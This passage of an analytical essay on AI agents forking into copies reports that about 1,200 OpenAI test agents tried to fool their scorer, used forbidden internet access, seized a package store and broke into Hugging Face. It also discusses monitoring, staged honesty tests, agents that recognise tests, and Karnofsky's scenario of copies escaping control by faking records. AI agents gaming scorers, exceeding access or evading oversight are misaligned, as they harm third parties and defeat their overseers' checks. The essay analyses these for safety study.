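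The agents also spread mistakes to one another. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the secret answers to their tasks. But they had read a paper about the test and concluded that the automated scorer would check their records and reject any answer they hadn't obtained in the intended way. They warned newcomers not to look at the answers and spent days looking for a way to fool this check. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how the check worked. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI hadn't used the check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

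The 1,200 agents had far more information as a group than any single agent, but the group acted on one wrong belief about the scorer, much as the haulage company's branches all assumed the owner wanted to retire. An isolated agent that had never heard the warnings might have submitted its answer and passed.

An operator also can't fully discard a branch that has sent messages to others. Resets sometimes returned an agent's memory to an earlier state, but its messages stayed on the board, where other agents could read them. According to OpenAI's report on the incident, on 19 July agents running a different internal model found material left by earlier agents and used it to regain administrator access to OpenAI's package store.

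Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several milestones that single agents of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, even with much more time. But they had no comparison group of isolated agents given the same amount of computation, and they find it hard to tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. They also had to rely on AI agents to read most of the records, and those agents made mistakes and may have exaggerated how well the group worked together. By 13 July, the group had broken into Hugging Face but still had no general method for fooling the scorer.

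### Warnings that didn't stop the agents

Large numbers made the agents easier to notice. In early July, before the attack on Hugging Face, agents used the package store so heavily that it stopped working, and this led OpenAI to investigate. If each agent had only a 1% chance of attracting attention, 700 agents would almost certainly attract some. Yet OpenAI had several warnings before it connected its agents with the attack:

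| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff trace it to the test and to a message board, but advise that the test needn't stop |
| 5 July | After the outage, OpenAI finds that agents have taken control of the package store and shuts it down |
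| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests with new restrictions |
| 8 July | Agents find another way to leave messages |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which shuts them out on 13 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to investigate its agents |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence linking them to the attack |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to a faster response, and explains in its report that the leaders responsible for handling incidents didn't grasp the importance of the message board at the time.

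Detection ends a campaign only if someone notices a failure, understands what it means and acts on it. If a defender notices 80% of failures, understands half of those and shuts the agent out in half of the cases it understands, d is only 0.2. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff noticed the agents' activity and traced its source, but they let the test continue.

To shut the agents out, OpenAI blocked the weaknesses it had found and gave the restarted agents a fresh package store, but within about two days agents were exchanging messages there. According to OpenAI, the research model's training had overlapped with the period when agents had a message board and internet access. Some of the earlier behaviour may therefore have survived in the model's weights, which wiping the board couldn't change.

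The agents' speed also mattered. OpenAI reports that they went from running code on one part of Hugging Face's system to having administrator access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. Hugging Face locked them out about two days after the break-in began. By then a large share of the agents had already stopped, all at about the same time early on 12 July, and Wijk and colleagues couldn't determine why. The decline in the attack is therefore poor evidence of how well the defence worked.

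OpenAI had also turned off safeguards that it uses in its products. In preliminary tests after the incident, it ran the agents' records through a system in which another model reviews risky actions before they take effect. OpenAI found that this system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record it examined. Flagging an action in an old record is easier than stopping a live attack, and agents that knew about the reviewer might have behaved differently. But if such a reviewer could raise d to 0.9, being able to retry would increase an agent's chance of success from 5% on a single attempt to less than 6% overall.

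## Rehearsal, copies and computing power on the human side

People rehearsed important acts long before software could be copied. Military officers play out a campaign against colleagues who play the enemy, and lawyers test a case on a mock jury. Some organisations give the same problem to two teams that don't talk to each other. The haulage company could prepare for its call in all these ways. The advantage its agent gains from forking therefore depends on how much forking adds to good human preparation, and on whether the owner can use the same tools.

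### A raid and its replica

In spring 2011, US Navy SEALs practised on a full-size replica of the compound in Pakistan where Osama bin Laden was thought to be living. On the night of the raid, one of their helicopters lost lift over the courtyard and crash-landed. The replica's outer walls were made of chain-link fencing, which let air escape, but the compound's solid walls trapped the air that the rotors pushed down. The night was also warmer than expected. The men climbed out and carried on, and a spare helicopter helped to take them home.

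More practice on the same replica would not have revealed the problem, just as more rehearsals with the same simulated owner can't reveal what she leaves out. The team's general habit of preparing for failures did help, because they had brought spare helicopters without knowing what would go wrong.

The planners also used rival judgements. Before the raid, analysts' estimates of the chance that bin Laden was there ranged from about 40% to 95%. Copies of one agent would probably have agreed more closely, which could have made the president more confident without giving him better information.

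### What people lack

People can't start two rehearsals from the same point. Suppose a manager practises a low offer in the morning and a job guarantee in the afternoon, and the second rehearsal goes better. The guarantee may be the better plan, or the manager may have warmed up. If two copies of an agent each rehearse one plan from the same snapshot, and the company repeats the comparison many times, any lasting difference in results comes from the plans, at least in the simulation.

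People also can't easily restart a rehearsal. A colleague playing the owner can't hear an argument for the first time twice, and lawyers need new jurors for each version of a case. Companies that build AI forecasters already benefit from restarts, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. They give a bot only the data available before some past event, look at its prediction, change its instructions, wipe its memory and ask again. This wouldn't work with human forecasters, who can't forget the result. However, the model may have read about the event in training and be remembering the outcome when it seems to predict it.

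Third, people have no way to send the best branch into the real call with all its experience. The company could have five negotiators practise one plan each, but the weakest negotiator might be the one who practised the best plan, and would then have to explain it to someone else. With forking, every branch is the same negotiator, so the company can send the one that practised the best plan. However, a human manager who practises 20 times has the advantage of remembering all 20 calls, while the winning branch remembers only its own unless the others leave notes.

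The earlier example shows roughly how much large numbers help. With a judge whose scores have a correlation of 0.5 with true quality, the best-scoring of the agent's 1,000 plans succeeds 42% of the time. If people write five plans of the same average quality and use the same judge, they reach about 34%. If the owner's former business partner advised them, and her judgement had a correlation of 0.8, they would need only about 30 plans to reach 42%. The company could also ask her to judge the agent's plans, though she would be unlikely to read all 1,000.

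### Who decides when an agent forks

To fork, an agent running on someone else's computers needs computing time and access to its own saved state, and the operator controls both. The operator may give it a tool for starting more agents, but can also limit the number or take the tool away. If the haulage company rents its model, the company holds the context and can start as many copies from it as it can pay for, but the provider holds the weights and can refuse to run the copies.

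The operator can also use forks to study the agent. Shulman suggested in 2010 that operators could learn what an emulation was loyal to by putting copies of it through psychological tests and staged situations, and by observing its software directly. Copies start with the same motives as the version they came from, so each copy's behaviour is evidence about the others. Their values might change with experience, but an operator could prevent this by running each copy only briefly.

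Shulman also applied restarts to arms control. Two countries that distrust each other could exchange teams of emulated inspectors and regularly return them to a saved state. An inspector could raise an alarm about a forbidden weapon but would forget any other secrets it had seen.

The haulage company could use staged situations to find out whether its agent would lie to the owner. Suppose the agent would invent a rival seller in 1% of calls where this seemed useful. If the company stages 300 such calls with separate copies, it has a 95% chance of catching at least one lie. It couldn't do this with a human negotiator, who would become suspicious after a few calls.

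### Telling a rehearsal from the real call

An agent learns about its situation only through its context. If the company runs 999 rehearsals and one real call from the same snapshot, and the text looks alike in all of them, each copy should put the chance that its call is real at 1 in 1,000. An agent that would lie only when fairly sure the call was real would therefore not lie in any of them.

This works only if the rehearsals contain no clues that they are rehearsals. A simulated owner may reply too quickly, or give the agent a suspiciously convenient chance to cheat. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues asked language models to distinguish records of tests from records of real use. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have correctly identified the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. By July 2026, the agents that broke into Hugging Face knew they were in a test and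 were trying to work out how it was scored.

If the company's agent recognises 90% of staged calls and behaves honestly in those, the chance that 300 staged calls expose a lie falls from 95% to 26%. The company could restore it to 95% by staging 3,000 calls. If the agent recognises every staged call, staging more calls won't help, and a perfect record in testing is no evidence of how it will behave with the real owner.

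Operators can build such tests better by forking a working agent. Everything before the fork really happened, so the operator has to fake only what comes after. In a test written from scratch, the whole history is invented, and any part of it can reveal that it is a test.

But the company wants rehearsals for two purposes that conflict. To explore plans, it may want copies to try bold moves they should avoid with the real owner, so it has to tell them which call is real, but to test the agent's honesty, it has to keep that secret. An agent that mistakes the real call for a rehearsal could make an offer the company never intended to honour.

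### When both sides have the same model

The owner's adviser can rent the same model and rehearse against a simulated buyer. Where one side's gain is the other's loss, equal preparation should roughly cancel out. Prediction markets, where people bet on future events, offer an example. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a developer whose AI turned $35 into about $2 million on the market Kalshi in seven months. The developer didn't expect to repeat this, because his AI had taken most of the easy money and people with similar AIs had begun to compete for the rest.

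A company sale is only partly a contest. Better preparation on both sides may give neither an advantage on price, but it could also show that the owner cares about her drivers' jobs and that the buyer can guarantee them at little cost. Both sides would then gain from having the model.

Greater computing power may give one side only a small lead. If the company compares 1,000 plans and the owner's adviser compares 10, using equally noisy judges, the company uses a hundred times the computation, and its choice will be about 0.85 standard deviations further above average than the adviser's. A better model or private information could matter more. In Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*, Veniamin Veselovsky, a co-founder of the forecasting company Preseen, expects AI systems to dominate prediction markets and leave little for small investors who can't afford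 them. He also worries that Russia or China may have better systems.

In computer security, attackers can still have the advantage when both sides have the same tools, because an attacker needs only one flaw while the defender has to deal with all of them. Suppose a system has 20 flaws and the defender's model has a 90% chance of finding and repairing each one, which is about the rate three leading models achieved together on CWE-bench. On average, two flaws will remain. If the attacker's model independently has a 90% chance of finding any given flaw, it has an 85% chance of finding at least one that the defender missed. If the defender makes a second independent search before the attack, that chance falls to about 17%.

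Shared blind spots made the haulage company's extra branches less useful, but they may help a defender whose attacker uses the same model. Copies tend to overlook the same things, so the attacker will often miss the flaws that the defender missed. In the extreme case, both find exactly the same flaws, and a defender who finds and fixes them first leaves the attacker nothing to find.

The hard part for a defender is often acting before the attacker does. The computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan point out in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, in May 2026 that organisations adopt new technology slowly, but an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to adopt anything. A hospital's own AI may find a flaw in minutes, but the hospital may then take weeks to test the repair on equipment that patients depend on.

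The break-in at Hugging Face shows how damaging such delays can be, since the agents gained administrator access within hours. The defenders could have let an AI cut off suspicious activity without waiting for approval, but the AI would sometimes have cut off legitimate customers too.

Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that governments can solve this by keeping powerful models away from attackers. The main techniques are widely known, and they think rival states can match the leading models within months. They would rather invest in defences throughout society, though they accept that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare.

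### Hundreds of millions of copies

Equal access protects people only if their AI systems work for them. In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Karnofsky asks what would happen if AI systems with roughly human abilities cooperated against humanity. He assumes that the first such system arrives around 2036. Using a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, he estimates that the developer could use the computing power that trained the system to run several hundred million copies of it for about a year each.

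The initial hundreds of millions of copies would be more than 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more hardware, and find ways to run more copies on the hardware they had. The starting number depends on the estimates of computation. If each copy took ten times as much computation to run, there would be tens of millions, still more than ten times the US armed forces.

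In this argument, the copies would do a great deal of ordinary skilled work, such as research, trading and programming, on different tasks at once. They would have to cooperate and escape the control of whoever owns the hardware, but they wouldn't have to be cleverer than people, simulate anyone accurately, or find one brilliant plan by comparing many.

Karnofsky accepts that people could make things harder for the AI systems by switching off servers. But he thinks a large population of them could probably find somewhere safe to run, for example by persuading human allies to rent servers, or by faking records so that a company's machines seemed to be doing their normal work. He also considers the objection that many companies and governments would have their own AI. This would create a balance of power if each system stayed loyal to its owner, but not if the systems joined forces. He expects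 some warning signs, and compares the situation to a revolution, where people may wait quietly until they have a real chance of winning.

The break-in at Hugging Face makes large-scale cooperation between agents more plausible. However, OpenAI had trained most of those 1,200 agents to work with others, and one mistaken belief misled the whole group. A group a hundred thousand times larger might organise itself better or spread its mistakes further.

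Karnofsky initially left open why AI systems would want to do this. He takes up the question in *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?* on Cold Takes, starting from the fact that the people who judge a model's answers make mistakes. Suppose a person trains a model by rewarding answers that seem right. A model that answers honestly will lose rewards whenever the person is mistaken. A model that works out what the person believes and gives that answer will do equally well when the person is right and better when the person is wrong, so training favors it.

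Karnofsky concludes that disaster is likely if developers use this kind of training to build powerful enough systems without specific countermeasures. Staged tests on forked copies are one possible countermeasure, but he expects such systems to hide the behaviour that testers are looking for. His argument is therefore weaker if operators can keep models unsure whether they are being tested.

### Forecasting as a test of human limits

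Narayanan and Kapoor expect much less from superior intelligence. Their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, compares AI to electricity and the internet. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people work in teams and have simple automated tools. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own interests. Human limitations leave a program plenty of room to do better at chess, but Narayanan and Kapoor think that much of the error in forecasting and persuasion comes from chance, and that skilled people are already close to the best possible performance.

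If they are right, a thousand branches can't predict the haulage firm's owner much better than an experienced negotiator can. The persuasion experiments of June 2026, in which AI outperformed elite debaters, are some evidence against their view. But changing an opinion about policy, or giving away part of a £1 bonus, is very different from acting against one's own interests.

Forecasting provides a clearer test, since events eventually show who was right. Metaculus (2026), a forecasting platform, projected in February that AI would overtake its professional forecasters by mid-2027. Several contests since then have been close:

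| 2026 | Contest | Result |
|---|---|---|
| January–May | Metaculus professionals against the best bots | Professionals narrowly ahead, within the margin of error |
| Spring | Metaculus Cup | People first and second, a bot third |
| July | ForecastBench | Several AI systems statistically level with "superforecasters", people with exceptional records |
| September | Metaculus Cup | Bots first, second and fifth |

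In the first contest, Metaculus combined the forecasts of ten professionals and compared them with the combined forecasts of ten leading bots on 99 questions. On a scale where zero means equal accuracy, the bots scored −1.25, with a 95% interval from −4.87 to 2.37. They had scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. Individually, nine of the ten professionals still did better than every bot.

In the same contest, adding bots to a team helped only up to a point. The best bot scored −4.51 by itself, and teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Larger teams did worse because the extra bots were less skilled. Copies of one good bot wouldn't have this problem, but they would share its mistakes.

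The September result surprised the forecasters, who had given a bot only a 15% chance of winning, according to Astral Codex Ten. Hindustan Times reports that the winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on his bot, which beat entries from four startups that had raised over $15 million between them. So far, a small budget hasn't been much of a handicap. But one tournament involves a lot of luck, the world's best forecasters don't necessarily enter, and the questions cover only a few months.

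ForecastBench has a different weakness, which the Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The human forecasts date from 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment that grows less reliable with time. The institute plans to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that the 2024 forecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers, whereas superforecasters normally work in teams. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the outcome, but working in teams was also part of Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction.

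Some of the AI systems' skill may also come from other people's forecasts. On questions taken from prediction markets, ForecastBench can show a system the current market price. Good Judgment notes that forecasts from an earlier model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench had reliably beaten the price it was given. The superforecasters hadn't either, though they and one AI system came close. The haulage company has no market price to copy when it predicts the owner's answer.

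Critics disagree about what the results mean for Narayanan and Kapoor. *AI is Not Normal Technology* says their predictions about forecasting and persuasion have already been falsified or soon will be. In Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Alexander takes more seriously the possibility that forecasting accuracy has a ceiling. A study of prediction markets found them only 3% more accurate than simple statistical models for sports and 6% for films, which might mean that most of the remaining error is chance. He still thinks there is about a 70% chance that forecasting won't level off near the best human performance. AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* expresses more doubt that progress will continue, but argues that a ceiling in forecasting would support Narayanan and Kapoor's wider view less than Alexander suggests.

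Narayanan hasn't moved far from that wider view. In Mounk's 2026 interview, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, he says that AI will transform the economy over decades, because so much has to happen before a new ability has its effects. That could be true even if AI became better than people at forecasting, since organisations would still have to learn to use the forecasts.

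Even if AI were only as accurate as the best human forecasters, a planner could afford many more forecasts. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost over $10,000 and take a week, according to Hindustan Times, while Alexander paid $8 for an AI forecast that took five minutes. At those prices, the haulage company could have 1,000 plans judged for $8,000 instead of more than $10 million. The owner's adviser could afford this too. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) observes that top forecasters already use AI to find information and check their own analysis.

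However, most of these contests don't test the kind of forecast needed to choose a plan, such as what the owner will do if the company makes a particular offer. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested such "if" questions about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions. Experts there thought AI had improved but was still behind the top superforecasters.

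Even a correct answer to an "if" question can mislead the company. Suppose records of past sales show that deals with job guarantees fail more often than others. This may be because buyers offer guarantees mainly to owners who are reluctant to sell, and the guarantees could still be helping. A forecaster relying on these records would correctly predict a low success rate for such deals, and the company might then drop the one offer that would have persuaded the owner.
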